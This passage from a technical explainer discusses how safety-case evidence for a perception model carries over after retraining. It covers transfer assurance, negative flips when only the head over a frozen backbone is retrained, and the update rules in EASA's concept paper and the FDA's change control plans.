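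In redevelopment, the developers retrain part of the model, repeat the AMLAS activities that the change affects, and update the safety case and the monitors. For example, if they add a small set of images of a new subclass, they have to justify how they collected and labelled them. Picardi and colleagues suggest that new assurance work on the old data or on frozen parts of the model "may be unnecessary".

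Partial assurance of incrementally learnt models would save much work, but Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no strategy for it yet. They also found no guidance on whether to respond to a model's poor performance on a subclass by gathering new data, relabelling existing data or narrowing the safety claim. In 2023, transfer assurance was an outline of a process, with no worked safety case to show that it was sound.

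### The speed-sign experiment and later work

A follow-up by Vardal and colleagues tested the monitoring part of the first stage, in which they train a monitor to predict a classifier's expected performance from a degraded image. Their classifier recognised seven speed limits in 32 × 32 pixel images, with 98% accuracy on 4,110 undegraded test images. They degraded these images with haze and blur to produce 25 data sets, with 102,750 images in all. After inspecting the first results, they lowered the maximum strengths of the haze and blur to avoid unrealistic images.

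The classifier's accuracy was at least 70% on 15 of the data sets, which were labelled as normal operation. It was between 40% and 70% on seven, which meant a lower top speed, and below 40% on three, which meant handing over or stopping. The monitor predicted the right label for 92% of the test images.

By comparison, a monitor that always answered "normal" would score 60%, since 15 of the 25 data sets count as normal. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before splitting them, so the monitor trained on the same 25 combinations of haze and blur that appeared in the test, and probably on other versions of the same signs. The experiment therefore does not show how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar combination or real fog. Vardal and colleagues call for more realistic tests and note that different thresholds would change the balance between missed dangers and false warnings.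 They did not test the central proposal of transfer assurance, because they did not retrain the sign classifier or reuse any part of a safety case.

Later publications mostly describe how to organise updates. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates, including one for managing updates and redeployment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical systems, recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change. Minor changes may then need only targeted regression tests, while a change in core behaviour may require evaluating the system again. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how their surroundings will change, warns that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update." It also reports that direct evidence for automatic re-certification of continuously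 updated systems is sparse.

### What a new head can do with frozen features

Suppose Ego's developers keep the backbone g frozen and retrain only the head h. The features g(x) stay the same for every image x, but the detector's output h(g(x)) can change because h has changed.

A head with two inputs shows what can go wrong. Let z₁ be the evidence for a person and z₂ the evidence for a fence, and let the detector report a pedestrian when its score is at least 1. The old head computes 2z₁ and ignores the fence. The new training images include many fences around empty building sites, so the new head learns 3z₁ − 2.5z₂:

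| Scene | Features (z₁, z₂) | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the open | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| Pedestrian behind a fence | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 |

The backbone's features have not changed, but the new head is more confident about the pedestrian in the open and misses the one behind the fence. The old safety case could correctly state that the fence did no harm, but that was true of the backbone combined with the old head.

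In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) found many such regressions in a real network. They trained only the last layer of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, first on half of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and then on all 100. For images of the original classes, the error rate rose from 13.28% to 19.44%, and 7.08% of the images were negative flips.

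Some regression is natural here, because the new model has twice as many classes to choose from. A car maker would face the same problem after adding a class such as "e-scooter rider", because the new detector could give that label to images that the old one labelled "pedestrian". Ricci and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the training loss. During training they add a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes, so the network has to separate the old classes more clearly to overcome it, and they remove the bonus afterwards. They also train the network to imitate the correct answers of the old model and of a new model trained in the ordinary way. Negative flips fell but still affected 3.26% of the images, even though the backbone had not changed. The error over all 100 classes was almost the same (19.51% against 19.60%).

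Freezing nevertheless allows developers to keep some evidence. For Ego, the division might look like this:

| Evidence | After retraining only the head |
|---|---|
| Origin, hash and licence of the backbone | Still valid |
| Labels and records of the old training images | Still valid if the requirements and ODD are the same |
| Tests that the backbone computes the right numbers on the car's computer | Still valid if the software and hardware are the same |
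| Probes that show which information the features contain | Still valid |
| Miss rates at 50 metres and in fog | Measure again |
| Tests with and without fences and other suspected cues | Repeat |
| Joint failures with the lidar detector | Measure again |
| Runtime monitor trained on the detector's accuracy | Relabel its training images and check it again |

Evidence about the frozen backbone alone remains valid after retraining, but all evidence about the detector's outputs must be produced again. The proposal by Picardi and colleagues is reasonable if "frozen portions" refers only to evidence about the backbone alone. Extending it to behaviour that depends on both the frozen and retrained parts would be unsafe.

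Freezing also makes the repeated tests cheaper. The developers can store the features of every test image and run only the new head on them. If the head is linear, with weights w, the score for an image changes by exactly

(w_new − w_old) · g(x),

so they can list the images whose scores fell most and inspect those first, including ones that are still just above the threshold.

### Changes under EASA's concept paper

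EASA sorts changes to an approved model into four types and lists which learning-assurance objectives apply again after each. Where an objective does not recur, the developer can take credit for the evidence from the earlier project:

| Change | EASA's example | Data | Training and model verification (15 objectives) | Installation on the target computer (11 objectives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site | A function approved for one airport moves to another | Nearly all recur | 12 recur | 10 recur |
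| New function | A model that detects aircraft must also detect drones | Nearly all recur | All recur | All recur |
| New toolchain | A newer version of the learning software | No new data work | All recur | All recur |
| New platform | Different hardware or software for running the model | No new data work | None recur | All recur |

Three further objectives apply again after every change. They require developers to confirm that the checks on the data, the trained model and the installed component were complete and correct.

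Yan and colleagues found that training the same network again was enough to produce thousands of negative flips. This supports the row for a new toolchain, which may look strict because the data and the task stay the same. A new platform doesn't change the weights but can change how the computer rounds numbers, so EASA requires new tests of the installed model.

EASA's four types of change omit the most ordinary update, such as Ego's developers adding foggy images while the ODD, function, software and computer stay the same. The closest type is a new site, which requires repeating the data work and most of the training objectives. EASA's table also divides the work by type of change, with no separate allowance for frozen layers, so it does not settle how much evidence about a backbone can carry over. Developers would naturally argue that point with the authority in the impact assessment under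 RU-01.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers settle in advance what they must show again when they retrain a model. They do this in a predetermined change control plan, which is part of the application to market the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the planned modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each one.

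The FDA issued a draft of this guidance in April 2023 and finalised the first version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The latest version dates from 18 August 2025. It covers AI-enabled devices in all three main routes to the US market, including premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices. It also explains when a modification still requires a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

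For a chest X-ray classifier, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the head on scans from a new type of machine. The plan could set in advance the size of the test set, the lowest acceptable accuracy for each disease, and the largest acceptable number of negative flips among scans that show a tumour. This makes it harder to excuse a regression after the manufacturer has paid for the new model. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) similarly places the retraining protocol in the original assurance plan.

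The FDA's approach suits changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as periodic retraining on new scans. EASA's table also helps with unplanned changes, but it lists only the objectives that developers must meet again and doesn't define what result would be good enough. Neither applies to cars, but Ego's developers could still use both ideas by listing the evidence that lapses after each type of change and agreeing on limits in advance for routine changes.

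For an update with new foggy images and a frozen backbone, developers might require the new detector to meet every original requirement on fresh test scenes, to show no significant excess of new misses on distant pedestrians in any weather, and to keep its joint failure rate with the lidar detector within the limit. If the update failed any of these, the old detector would stay in the car. Developers would also keep the old weights after a successful update, so that they could restore them if the monitors detected problems on the road.
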